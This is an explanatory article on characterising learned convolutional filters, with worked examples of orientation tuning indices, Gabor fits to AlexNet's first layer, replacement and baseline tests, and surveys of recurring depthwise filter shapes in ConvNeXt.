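# Describing what learned visual features respond to: edges, orientation and texture in neural networks

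## Learned features, fixed descriptors and ways to test a summary

An artificial neural network for images passes a picture's pixel values through layers of simple arithmetic and returns an output, such as the name of the object in the picture. The numbers that govern the arithmetic, called weights, start out random, and a training procedure adjusts them little by little until the outputs match the labels on a large collection of example images. The finished network contains thousands of small filters, each giving a high number for some image patterns and a low number for others. Because no one chose the weights by hand, people have to examine the trained network to find out which patterns each filter responds to.

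For most of its history, computer vision relied on formulas that engineers wrote to measure useful properties of images. In *From BoW to CNN*, a survey of texture research, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018) place the turning point in 2012, when a deep convolutional network set a record in image classification and the field moved to learned features. Researchers still use the concepts behind the older formulas to describe learned features. For example, they can measure which edge angle or stripe spacing produces the strongest response from a learned filter. Neuroscientists had been taking the same measurements from cells in the visual cortex since the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel in 1959.

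Such measurements produce a summary, which is a short description of a learned feature using image measures with known formulas or a few fitted parameters. Being short makes a summary useful, but it also means the summary always leaves something out.

### How a convolutional layer computes a response

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters (also called kernels), and each filter is a small grid of weights. The layer places a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, and adds up the products to get the filter's response to that patch.

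A 3×3 filter whose rows are all −1, 0, 1 gives a response of 120 on a patch whose rows are all 10, 10, 50, because each row contributes −10 + 0 + 50 = 40. On a patch of uniform brightness, the positive and negative weights cancel and the response is 0. The layer slides the filter along by a pixel and repeats the sum with the same weights until it has covered the image. The resulting grid of responses is one output map of the layer, usually called a unit or channel. Most networks also add a constant to each sum and then set negative results to zero, a step called ReLU (rectified linear unit).

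A colour image has three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, so a 5×5 filter in the first layer has 5×5×3 = 75 weights. A filter in the second layer does the same arithmetic on the first layer's output maps instead of on pixels. If the first layer has 64 units, a 3×3 filter in the second has 3×3×64 = 576 weights.

A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its response at one position. For a 3×3 filter in the first layer, this is 3×3 pixels. A second layer of 3×3 filters widens it to 5×5 and a third to 7×7. Layers that skip positions as they slide widen it much faster. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) gives sides of 7, 27, 75, 107 and 139 pixels for the five convolutional layers of VGG-M, an image classifier.

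Pixels near the centre of a receptive field influence the output more than those near its edge. In a stack of three 3×3 layers with every weight equal to one, the central pixel reaches the output by 49 paths and a corner pixel by one. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), Luo, Li and colleagues show that, in general, the influence of pixels tends towards a Gaussian curve around the centre. The width of this curve grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the receptive field grows in direct proportion to it. By their formula, a stack of 20 equal-weight 3×3 layers has a receptive field 41 pixels wide, but about 95% of the influence along each axis comes from the middle 15. They call this inner zone the "effective receptive field". Confusingly, *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons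 in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2017) uses the same term for the whole area that can influence a unit.

First-layer units are easy to describe because their weights connect directly to red, green and blue, so anyone can print a filter as a tiny colour picture. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) explains that a weight one layer further in gives only how strongly some earlier unit raises or lowers the response, which means little until one knows what the earlier unit responds to. It compares the problem to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where the analyst has to invent names for the stored values before the instructions make sense. In InceptionV1, another image classifier, *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* shows a unit for circles whose strongest inputs include earlier units for curves. The description "circle unit" therefore depends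 on the description "curve unit", and could be wrong if the earlier units were misdescribed. ReLU also changes the responses between layers, so no single grid of pixel weights is equivalent to a later unit.

### Edge, orientation, spatial frequency and texture

An edge is a line across which brightness or colour changes sharply. The gradient is the change in brightness at a point, and it has a size and a direction (towards the brighter side). Direction covers 360°, but orientation, the angle at which a line lies, covers only 180° because a line turned by half a circle is the same line.

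Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles in a striped pattern over a given distance, so fine stripes have a high spatial frequency. The standard stimulus for measuring it is the sinusoidal grating, a pattern of stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave. A grating is defined by its orientation, spatial frequency and phase, which is the position of the stripes. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) used 720 gratings, combining 36 orientations, five frequencies and four phases, to study vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and mix information across all of them from the first layer on. They kept the frequencies low enough that the patch grid would not register fine stripes as coarser ones.

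Texture is hard to define in this way. Liu and colleagues describe it as the spatial organisation of a set of basic elements, anywhere from random to perfectly regular, and note that the meaning depends on the purpose. Most computational work follows the vision scientist Béla Julesz's 1962 proposal that image statistics can model a texture. These statistics are averages and correlations over a region, and they don't record where things are within it.

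### A fixed descriptor worked by hand

A fixed descriptor is an image measure whose formula a person chose. One example is the histogram of gradient orientations. For each pixel with neighbours on all sides, the method subtracts the left neighbour from the right one and the upper from the lower, which gives a horizontal and a vertical change. These two changes determine the gradient's size and angle. The histogram has nine bins of 20° covering 0° to 180°, and the method adds each pixel's gradient size to the bin that contains its angle.

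Here are two patches of 4×4 pixels:

```
Patch A              Patch B
 0   0   0  30        0  30  30  30
 0   0   0  30       40  70  70  70
 0   0   0  30       40  70  70  70
40  40  40  70       40  70  70  70
```

Only the four inner pixels have a full set of neighbours. In patch A, the upper-left one has no change in either direction. The upper-right one has a horizontal change of 30 and no vertical change, giving a size of 30 at 0°. The lower-left one has a vertical change of 40 and no horizontal change, giving a size of 40 at 90°. The lower-right one has both changes, so by Pythagoras' theorem its size is 50, at about 53°. The histogram has 30 in the 0°–20° bin, 50 in the 40°–60° bin, 40 in the 80°–100° bin, and zero in the other six.

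Patch B has the same four gradients as patch A but at different pixels, so its histogram is the same. Patch A is a dark square with a lighter border on the right and below (average brightness 17.5), while patch B is a bright square with a darker border on the left and above (average brightness 52.5). The histogram discards absolute brightness and the position of each gradient, so it does not record which edges are next to each other. This is deliberate, and it helps HOG, a descriptor that became popular for finding pedestrians, because a person remains recognisable when an arm moves by a few pixels.

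The loss can be serious when a histogram is used to describe a learned filter. The −1, 0, 1 filter from above, placed over the upper-left 3×3 pixels, gives 0 on patch A and 90 on patch B. No rule that uses only the histogram can reproduce both numbers.

### Tuning curves and the orientation selectivity index

A tuning curve plots a unit's response against one property of the stimulus. The simplest one to work out uses a brightness ramp, a patch that brightens steadily in a direction θ. Let the central pixel have brightness 100 and let brightness rise by 10 per pixel in direction θ. A pixel x steps to the right and y steps down from the centre then has brightness

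$$100 + 10\,(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta).$$

The filter, whose three rows are each −1, 0, 1, cancels the constant 100 and the y term, which is the same on both sides of a row. Each row gives 10 cos θ − (−10 cos θ) = 20 cos θ, and the three rows together give 60 cos θ. This is a horizontal derivative filter, so its response is greatest for a ramp that brightens to the right, zero for one that brightens downwards, and negative for one that brightens to the left.

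A blob filter with rows 1, 2, 1, then 2, 4, 2, then 1, 2, 1 gives equal weights to pixels on opposite sides of the centre. The ramp raises one pixel in each pair by as much as it lowers the other, so the changes cancel. The weights add up to 16, so the response is 1600 for every θ.

Two ramps in opposite directions have the same orientation, so the experimenter gets a curve over orientation by keeping the stronger of the two responses, which turns 60 cos θ into |60 cos θ|.

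| Ramp direction | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 150° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative filter | 60 | 52 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 52 |
| Blob filter | 1600 | 1600 | 1600 | 1600 | 1600 | 1600 |

An orientation selectivity index (OSI) compresses such a curve into one number. The common two-point version compares the response at the preferred orientation with the response at right angles to it:

$$\mathrm{OSI} = \frac{R_{\text{pref}} - R_{\text{orth}}}{R_{\text{pref}} + R_{\text{orth}}}$$

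The derivative filter scores (60 − 0)/(60 + 0) = 1 and the blob filter scores (1600 − 1600)/3200 = 0. Papers use different denominators, as Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014) warn in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*. Some divide by the preferred response alone, so a unit that responds half as strongly at right angles to its preferred orientation scores 0.5 instead of 0.33.

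The alternative uses the whole curve. Draw each response as an arrow whose length is the response and whose angle is 2θ (doubled, so that 0° and 180° coincide), add the arrows, and divide the length of the sum by the total length of all the arrows:

$$L = \frac{\left|\sum_k R(\theta_k)\,e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k R(\theta_k)}$$

For the six samples in the table, the derivative filter has an L of 82/224, about 0.37, which settles at one third with finer sampling. The blob filter again scores 0. The derivative filter is therefore perfectly selective by the two-point index but only modestly selective by L. L reaches 1 only if a unit responds to a single orientation, whereas the two-point index ignores responses between the peak and the orientation at right angles to it. Some papers report the circular variance, 1 − L, which is lower for more selective units.

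How much the two-point index misses is clear from a result by Lindeberg (2023), in *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor*. He analysed smooth derivative filters that are κ times as long along the edge as they are wide across it. With sine gratings, and with the frequency adjusted to give the best response at each orientation, the tuning curve is

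$$\frac{|\cos\theta|}{\sqrt{\cos^2\theta + \kappa^2\sin^2\theta}}.$$

For κ = 1 this is |cos θ|, the same curve that the ramps gave. Longer filters have narrower curves, and his formula for the vector index gives 0.33, 0.46 and 0.57 for κ of 1, 2 and 4. The two-point index is 1 in every case, because the response at right angles is always zero. If the experimenter holds the frequency fixed instead, the curves of the elongated filters are even narrower, so readers need to know the protocol to interpret a published tuning width.

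An index can also be high when there is little or no real selectivity. Mazurek and colleagues simulated a cell with no orientation preference, added random noise to its responses, and obtained 0.58 on the version of the index that divides by the preferred response. The "preferred" orientation was just the one where the noise was largest. A trained network normally gives the same response to the same image every time, but picking a maximum still inflates the index. Mohan and colleagues select the spatial frequency that gives each unit its highest index. To correct for this, they shuffle the orientation labels many times, select the best of the same five frequencies for each shuffle, and count a unit as selective only if its real index beats at least about 95% of the shuffled ones.

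Their index has another weakness that the shuffling does not fix. Because responses can be negative, they subtract each curve's lowest value before computing L. A unit whose responses range from 1000 to 1001 then gets the same score as a unit whose curve has the same shape but ranges from 0 to 1, although orientation hardly affects the first unit.

Both indices assume one peak. A unit that responds equally to vertical and horizontal edges, and to no orientation in between, scores 0 on both, the same as the blob. Units with several peaks may be common in networks. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex and convolutional networks* (2016) plotted responses to images of rotating objects and found that network units typically had several peaks, while neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex (a late stage of visual processing) often had one.

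### Weights, responses and pooled statistics

A researcher can base a summary on a filter's weights, a unit's responses, or statistics pooled over an image region, and this choice determines which errors the summary can contain.

A network's weights can be read directly, which makes them the most direct source for a summary. One fits a simple shape to the grid of weights, often a Gabor filter (a grating under a bell-shaped window), and reports the fitted angle, frequency and size. Neuroscientists can rarely do this because they must reconstruct a cell's receptive field from a large number of recordings, and Lindeberg notes that far more measurements of tuning exist than of reconstructed fields. Beyond the first layer, summaries from weights can mislead. Voss and colleagues describe units in InceptionV1 that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse pattern whichever side the fine pattern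 is on. One can estimate the effect of a unit two layers back by multiplying the weights of successive layers together and ignoring the nonlinear steps. For these boundary units, the contributions from the two cases cancel and the estimate is near zero, although the earlier units have a strong influence in both.

Responses avoid this problem because they include the effect of every nonlinear step. The tuning curves above are based on responses, and so are the indices in *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity*, which rank units by how strongly their activity is associated with some property of the image or with its label. But a summary based on responses covers only the stimuli tested. It also does not determine the weights. Lindeberg found that a Gabor filter's tuning narrows both when its window gets longer and when more stripes fit inside it, so a narrow curve could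 come from either.

Pooled statistics describe an image region through many filters together and reveal little about any single unit. In the approach that dominated texture recognition before 2012, as Liu and colleagues describe it, a program cuts an image into small patches, matches each patch to the nearest entry in a dictionary of typical patches, and counts the matches. The resulting histogram doesn't record position, and neither does the gradient histogram of patches A and B. Averages and correlations of a network's responses also discard position. Descriptions of single units can involve pooling too. Mohan and colleagues average each unit's response over the whole image before they compute its tuning curve, so a unit that is sharply tuned in one corner and differently tuned in another may look untuned.

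### Four tests of a summary

The fit test measures how closely a summary matches the data used to produce it, often as the share of the variation that it accounts for. On ramps, the rule "60 cos θ" fits the derivative filter exactly. A good fit establishes little more than that the description is flexible enough for these data. For example, nine adjustable numbers will reproduce any 3×3 filter perfectly without explaining anything about it.

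The prediction test uses the summary to predict responses to images that were not used in the fitting. For example, the good fit on ramps might suggest that the filter responds to horizontal change in brightness. In vertical stripes one pixel wide, with columns of 0, 100, 0, 100, brightness changes sharply from left to right, so this summary predicts a large response. The actual response is 0, because the left and right neighbours of every pixel are equal. The summary must also include spatial frequency, because this filter responds most to stripes that repeat every four pixels. Passing a prediction test establishes only that a summary holds for images like those in the test, so success on gratings does not guarantee success on photographs. Passing also does not show whether the rest of the network uses the unit.

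A replacement test checks whether a summary of a learned filter captures what matters for the network's performance. The researcher replaces the filter with one built from the summary, such as a clean filter computed from the fitted parameters, and measures the network's accuracy again. If accuracy holds up, whatever the summary left out was not needed for this task on these images. But accuracy would also hold up if the filter had never mattered, so the result must be compared with the accuracy after deleting the filter. Retraining the remaining layers after the swap further weakens the conclusion, because those layers can adapt to the substitute. If accuracy drops, the summary may have missed something essential, or small errors may have grown in later layers that were not trained on such inputs.

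The baseline test computes the same summary for an untrained or random network. The ramps above show why it is needed. An arbitrary 3×3 filter whose weights sum to zero, such as one with rows (2, −1, 0), (1, −3, 2) and (−2, 0, 1), has a response of about 28 cos(θ + 45°) to them. This is a clean cosine with a preferred direction and a two-point index of 1. The same holds for any filter whose weights sum to zero, unless it gives no response to any ramp, so a perfect score on ramps is not evidence of learning. Gratings at several frequencies are a more demanding test, but random filters will often show some preference there too. The label shuffling in *IRIS* can't show that a unit's tuning was learned, because it tests whether the tuning exceeds chance, and a random filter's tuning can do that.

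Passing a baseline test shows that training contributed the property, but not that the summary is accurate or that the network relies on the property. A property that fails the test may still be real, in which case it belongs to the architecture. For example, Luo and colleagues found that pixels at the center of a receptive field have the most influence, which falls off in a bell shape even in networks with random weights. The bell shape therefore needs no training, but its width does depend on training. In the networks they trained on real images, the width started small and grew.

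## The first layer of AlexNet described as edge and colour filters

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) describe AlexNet, the network that set the 2012 record, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained it to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, into 1,000 classes. In that year's competition, seven such networks averaged together left the right label out of their five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, a measure called top-5 error. The runner-up, which relied on hand-designed features, had a top-5 error of 26.2%.

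AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 11×11×3 weights, which move across the image four pixels at a time. Together they have 34,848 weights, less than a thousandth of the network's 60 million. Each filter is large enough to show a visible pattern as a colour picture. The pictures show stripes and edges at many angles and widths, along with coloured blobs.

The grey and coloured filters also fall into two groups of 48. The network did not fit in one graphics card's memory, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split it across two and connected the second layer on each card only to the first-layer units on the same card. In every run, whatever the random starting weights, the filters on one card were largely indifferent to colour and those on the other were largely colour-specific. The researchers attribute this specialisation to the restricted connections, so the even split is partly a product of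 the hardware.

### Fitting a Gabor function

Krizhevsky and colleagues described the filters by eye. To turn such a description into numbers, researchers usually fit a Gabor function, the windowed grating from the previous section:

$$g(x,y)=A\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2+\gamma^2 y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x'+\varphi)$$

Here x′ and y′ are pixel coordinates after shifting the origin to the filter's centre and turning the axes by θ:

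$$x'=(x-x_0)\cos\theta+(y-y_0)\sin\theta,\qquad y'=-(x-x_0)\sin\theta+(y-y_0)\cos\theta$$

| Parameter | What it sets |
|---|---|
| A | Overall strength of the weights |
| x₀, y₀ | Position of the window's centre |
| θ | Direction across the stripes (0° gives vertical stripes) |
| f | Spatial frequency, in cycles per pixel |
| φ | Phase: 0° puts a bright stripe in the centre, ±90° puts an edge there |
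| σ | Width of the window across the stripes |
| γ | Shape of the window: below 1, it is longer along the stripes than across them |

Fitting by least squares means finding the eight values that minimise the sum of squared differences between g and the learned weights. A program starts from a guess, computes this sum, and adjusts the values until no small change reduces it. The program can get stuck at a poor solution, so it is sensible to start it from several guesses.

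Take this invented 5×5 greyscale filter, whose weights add up to zero:

```
 0  -3   0   4  -1
-1  -6   0   7   0
 0  -9   0   8   1
 1  -7   1   6  -1
 1  -2  -1   3  -1
```

It looks like a vertical edge, so a reasonable guess is θ = 0°, φ = −90°, one cycle every four pixels (f = 0.25) and a centred round window (γ = 1). The cosine then equals 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 across the five columns. With σ = 1.5, the window scales the five rows of the two non-zero columns by 0.33, 0.64, 0.80, 0.64 and 0.33.

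For a given shape, the best amplitude A is the sum of the products of weight and shape divided by the sum of the squared shape values. Here that is 34.2/3.36, or about 10.2. The fitted right-hand column is therefore 3.4, 6.5, 8.2, 6.5, 3.4, against learned weights of 4, 7, 8, 6, 3. Over the whole filter, the squared differences sum to 13.2 and the squared weights to 362, so the fit accounts for 1 − 13.2/362, or 96%, of the variance. This falls to 92% with σ = 1, to 94% with σ = 2, and to almost zero with horizontal stripes (θ = 90°).

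The fit gives the orientation, frequency and phase directly. The bandwidth is the range of frequencies to which the filter responds at half its peak strength or more. Its limits are f ± 0.187/σ, which here gives 0.125 and 0.375 cycles per pixel. The upper limit is three times the lower one, so the bandwidth is about 1.6 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency).

Eight parameters compress the 363 weights in each of AlexNet's first-layer filters. Many later networks start with 3×3 filters, which have only nine weights per colour channel, so eight parameters hardly compress them.

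### Published fits and what they leave out

Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, fitted Gabor functions to a layer of 64 filters, each 7×7, in a network they had trained on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For the 48 filters that fitted best, the average correlation between a filter and its fit was 0.926, or about 86% of the variance. The other 16, some of which had more complex shapes, fitted less well, so the average for the whole layer must be lower. The network also had a single learned filter in front of this layer, and without it the oriented filters were mixed with round, blob-like ones.

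*Learning V1 Simple Cells with Vector Representation of Local Content* (2019) reports fits for every unit of a model of local image content and motion, rather than for a selection of units. On average, the fits explained 0.83 of the variance, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, fitted a simplified Gabor function with a round window to AlexNet's filters. In the first layer, the median root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared difference) was below 0.04, and 95% of the errors were below 0.15. For comparison, they added noise to a perfect Gabor filter and found that about 6% noise produced an error of 0.04. The worst-fitting filters were flat or had no visible structure, which they attributed to failed learning.

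Their measure is harder to interpret than a share of variance because it depends on the size of the weights. The invented filter above has a root-mean-square error of 0.73. Dividing all its weights by 100 reduces the error to 0.007, although the fit is exactly as good. The smaller errors they report for AlexNet's deeper layers may therefore partly reflect smaller weights.

Colour is a bigger omission. A Gabor function describes one grid of numbers, but a first-layer filter has three, one for each colour channel. In a grey filter the three grids are nearly identical, so one function can describe them all. A colour-opponent filter has positive weights for one colour and negative weights for another at the same place. If its red weights are the exact negatives of its green weights and its blue weights are zero, averaging the three grids leaves nothing to fit. Such a filter also does not respond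 to grey images. Bertoni and colleagues removed colour from their images, and the model of Hadji and Wildes has no term for it, so neither study describes what distinguishes the colour-specific half of AlexNet's filters.

A Gabor function with f = 0 and γ = 1 is a round Gaussian that fits a blob well, but its orientation θ is meaningless. The fitting program still returns a value for θ, and a chart of preferred orientations will include that value unless someone filters it out.

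### Replacing the learned filters

The cleanest replacement test would put the fitted Gabor filters into a trained network and leave all its other weights unchanged. *Gabor filter incorporated CNN for compression* (2021) comes close to this. It trains two classifiers, replaces their first-layer filters with Gabor fits, and then trains the networks further. It reports no loss of accuracy from the fitting, although the later layers could also adapt during the extra training. The filters hardly changed during that training even when they were free to leave the Gabor shape, which suggests that the fits were already good solutions.

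Other experiments use the substitute layer from the start and train the later layers from scratch. Sarwar, Panda and Roy (2017), in *Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks*, used six fixed Gabor filters at steps of 30° in a small network for handwritten digits. Alekseev and Bobe (2019), in *GaborNet*, trained AlexNet on ImageNet with first-layer filters that had to remain Gabor functions but whose parameters training could adjust. Their experiment tests whether the Gabor shape is sufficient, but not a bank of filters chosen in advance.

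A scattering transform replaces more than one layer. It convolves the image with wavelets, which are Gabor-like filters at several sizes and orientations, and keeps only the magnitude of each response, discarding the phase. It then averages the magnitudes over small windows. None of these steps is learned. Oyallon, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018) use three sizes, eight orientations and windows of 8×8 pixels in *Compressing the Input for CNNs with the First-Order Scattering Transform*. With a plain local average added, each block of 64 pixels becomes 25 numbers per colour. They report that a network trained on these numbers performs on a par with ResNet-50, a standard classifier with 50 layers.

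An earlier version in *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017) applies the wavelets a second time to the magnitude maps, which gives 217 numbers per colour. Researchers put a 10-layer ResNet after it and compared this with an ordinary 18-layer ResNet trained with the same settings.

| Substitute for the learned filters | Task | Result with the substitute | Result with learned filters |
|---|---|---|---|
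| Fixed Gabor first layer (Sarwar and colleagues) | Handwritten digits | 0.62% accuracy loss | 99.09% accuracy |
| Fixed Gabor filters in both convolutional layers (Sarwar and colleagues) | Handwritten digits | 5.85% accuracy loss | 99.09% accuracy |
| Gabor first layer with trained parameters (Alekseev and Bobe) | ImageNet | 56.01% accuracy | 56.68% accuracy |
| Fixed scattering transform (*Scaling the Scattering Transform*) | ImageNet | 11.4% top-5 error | 11.1% top-5 error |

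Most of these substitutes lower performance only slightly. The exception is the digit network with fixed Gabor filters in both convolutional layers, where the loss of 5.85% is large for such an easy task. However, the scattering network had slightly more parameters than the network it was compared with, 12.8 million against 11.7 million. A later paper, *Efficient Hybrid Network* (2022), describes a significant performance gap between such hybrids and fully trained networks, so how close the hybrids come may depend on which networks are compared.

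These results would be good evidence for the Gabor description if an arbitrary substitute did much worse. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, tested a random substitute on CIFAR-10 by freezing the first layer of VGG networks at its starting weights and training the rest. The deep versions had almost the same accuracy and loss as fully trained networks, apparently because the later layers compensated. So if a network performs well when its later layers are trained around a Gabor bank, this shows that those layers can work with the bank, but not that the Gabor fit captures what the learned filters contributed. Chowers and Weiss used small images, though, and a random first layer might do worse on ImageNet.

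### Why edge filters appear without a classification task

Methods that never see a label also produce Gabor-like filters. Sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied to natural images in 1996, looks for a dictionary of small patterns d₁, d₂, … from which one can rebuild any image patch p using only a few at a time. It minimises

$$\Big\|p-\sum_i a_i d_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|a_i|$$

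over many patches. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, with a weight of λ, pushes most of the coefficients aᵢ to zero. Photographs contain many edges, and one pattern that matches an edge can replace a large number of separate pixel values, so edge-like patterns keep the cost low. Independent component analysis starts from a different goal, filters whose responses are as statistically independent as possible, and also arrives at oriented edge filters when applied to natural images.

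The patterns in a dictionary depend on its size. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* (Wu, Rockwell and colleagues, 2021) explains that a complete dictionary for a patch of 12×12 pixels needs 144 patterns. Dictionaries up to that size contain mostly Gabor filters, while larger ones also contain corners, curves and crosses. Wu, Rockwell and colleagues found that these more varied patterns predicted the responses of neurons in the monkey's primary visual cortex better than Gabor filters did, so the Gabor function doesn't fully describe even the cells for which neuroscientists adopted it.

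In *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics*, Loxley (2013) kept the Gabor formula and learned only the distribution of its parameters from natural images. Learning mattered most for size, elongation and frequency, and gave no apparent benefit for orientation and phase.

Chowers and Weiss trained classifiers on true and random labels. They split image patches into their principal components, which for natural images are close to waves of different frequencies, and measured how strongly the first layer's filters together responded to each one. They call this the layer's energy profile. Profiles from true and random labels had correlations between 0.90 and 0.96 on three datasets. Both peaked at intermediate frequencies, while the profile of untrained filters was nearly flat. Compared with the untrained baseline, training therefore adds this peak, even when the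 labels are random.

For a simplified two-layer linear network, they derived the reason. After t training steps of size η, the layer's sensitivity to a component whose strength in the images is λ is proportional to

$$\frac{\left|1-(1-\eta\lambda^2)^t\right|}{\lambda}.$$

With η = 0.5, t = 200, and components of strength 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the formula gives sensitivities of 1.0, 6.3 and 1.0. These components stand for low, intermediate and high frequencies, because low frequencies are the strongest in natural images. Training has had time to equalise the strong components but has barely begun on the weakest one, so sensitivity peaks at intermediate frequencies. The labels do not appear in the formula because the derivation assumes that they are uncorrelated with any single component, which Chowers and Weiss found to be nearly true for real labels.

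The energy profile does not show the shape of individual filters, because mixing a layer's filters by a rotation leaves the profile unchanged. The random-label experiment therefore accounts for the preferred frequencies but not the edge shapes. The evidence that edge shapes need no labels comes from sparse coding.

Hadji and Wildes argue that the filters result from convolution itself, not from image statistics. Convolving a sine wave with any filter gives a sine wave of the same frequency, and restricting that wave to a small window gives a Gabor filter. In support, they cite Ralph Linsker's 1986 work, in which oriented filters emerged from random noise images. Their argument does not explain why sparse coding on separate patches, which involves no convolution, also tends to produce Gabor filters. On either account, a Gabor-like first layer is weak evidence about what a network needs to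 recognise objects.

### Newer networks

The same pattern appears in more recent convolutional networks. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) fitted Gabor functions to the first layers of three networks, one of them trained with labels in the usual way, and found oriented filters at several scales in all three. Fixed Gabor banks are also still used. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) includes experiments with VOneNets, whose first stage is a Gabor bank with parameters drawn from measurements of neurons.

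It's less clear whether vision transformers learn Gabor-like filters. Their first step, the patch embedding, applies each filter once to every square patch, usually of 16×16 pixels, so a filter has 768 weights. The arithmetic and image statistics are the same as in AlexNet, but AlexNet applies ReLU to each first-layer unit separately, so it matters which pattern belongs to which unit. A transformer's next layers begin by mixing all the units, which can largely undo any earlier mixing. Individual patch filters could therefore look unlike Gabor functions even if the whole set captured the same edges and frequencies. The energy profile would describe them better than separate Gabor fits because mixing does not affect it. The grating experiments that Mohan and colleagues ran on vision transformers in 2026 measure responses, so they can show a unit's orientation tuning but not whether its weights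 have a Gabor shape.

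## Eight filter types that describe a whole ConvNeXt network

In AlexNet, only the first layer's filters can each be shown as one small picture, because deeper filters span dozens or hundreds of input maps. Since 2017, many convolutional networks have used depthwise-separable convolutions, in which each spatial filter applies to only one map, so one small picture can show a filter at any depth. A group at TU Wien and MIT found that these filters repeat so often that eight of them can replace all 6,624 in one modern network, with some loss of accuracy.

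### One spatial filter per channel

An ordinary convolutional layer with C input channels and C output channels has a separate k×k grid of weights for every pair of input and output, which makes k²C² weights. A depthwise-separable layer does the work in two steps. The depthwise step slides one k×k filter over each input channel, so C maps go in, C maps come out, and no channel affects another. The pointwise step then computes each output map as a weighted sum of these C maps, one position at a time. With ∗ for the sliding operation, X for input maps and Y for output maps, the two kinds of layer compute

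$$\text{ordinary: } Y_i=\sum_j K_{ij} * X_j \qquad\qquad \text{separable: } Y_i=\sum_j W_{ij}\,(K_j * X_j)$$

In the first formula, each pair of channels has its own grid K<sub>ij</sub>. In the second, each input channel has one grid K<sub>j</sub>, and W<sub>ij</sub> is a single number. A depthwise-separable layer is therefore an ordinary layer in which all the grids applied to one input channel must be multiples of the same grid. It needs k²C + C² weights. For 7×7 filters and 96 channels, that is 13,920 weights, compared with 451,584 for an unrestricted layer.

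ConvNeXt is a convolutional network from 2022 whose design borrows from vision transformers. Most of the experiments below use ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, which has 18 blocks in four stages. The stages have 3, 3, 9 and 3 blocks with 96, 192, 384 and 768 channels. Each block has one 7×7 depthwise filter per channel, so the network has 288 + 576 + 3,456 + 2,304 = 6,624 of these filters. Their 324,576 weights are about 1.2% of the network's 28 million parameters, and nearly all the rest are in the pointwise steps.

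Within a block, only the depthwise step combines neighbouring positions. Positions are also combined by the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, and by the convolutions between stages, which shrink the maps. The eight-filter description does not cover these layers.

### Surveys of trained filters

Researchers were collecting filters from many networks and looking for common shapes before the work on ConvNeXt. In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) gathered 1,464,797,156 filters of size 3×3 from 647 trained networks, covering 11 tasks and 71 datasets. An earlier paper, *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters*, presented over half a billion filters.

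Gavrikov and Keuper divided each filter by its largest absolute weight and then ran a principal component analysis. This gives nine 3×3 grids, ordered so that each accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. Any scaled filter is the average filter plus a weighted sum of the nine grids. Over the whole collection, the first grid accounted for 40% of the variance and the first three for 70%. They compared groups of networks by how the weights in these sums were distributed, and found little difference between tasks or between kinds of image. Most of the differences they found came from layers whose filters were close to zero, nearly identical to each other, or apparently random.

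To recognise random-looking layers, they generated random filters and measured how evenly the nine grids shared the variance, which gave a baseline for whole layers. In most trained layers, the variance is spread much less evenly, so training leaves a common structure in 3×3 filters. But nine grids can reproduce any 3×3 filter exactly, so the analysis describes the filters collectively and doesn't simplify any single one.

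Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) studied depthwise filters in *Unveiling the Unseen*. They first looked at random samples, in which filters from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, which use ordinary convolutions, showed no visible structure beyond the early layers, whereas depthwise filters showed clear, recurring patterns even in the deepest layers. The researchers excluded each network's first layer because it learns the Gabor-like filters already known from AlexNet.

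They then collected over a million filters each for the sizes 5×5 and 7×7, subtracted each filter's mean and scaled it to length one, so that only its shape remained. They trained an autoencoder on these filters, which is a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. Theirs compressed each filter to a single number between 0 and 1. They fed 500 evenly spaced numbers into the rebuilding half to get a continuous series of filter shapes, and labelled ten stretches of it by hand. The shapes resembled a difference of Gaussians (a narrow bell-shaped bump minus a wider one, giving a positive centre with a weak negative surround), its first and second derivatives, and crosses.

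To measure what share of real filters the series covers, they generated 10,000 shapes from it and classified a 7×7 filter if its cosine dissimilarity to the nearest shape was below 0.3. They classified 97.3% of the filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, 80.7% in HorNet Tiny (another depthwise network) and 56.6% in ConvMixer.

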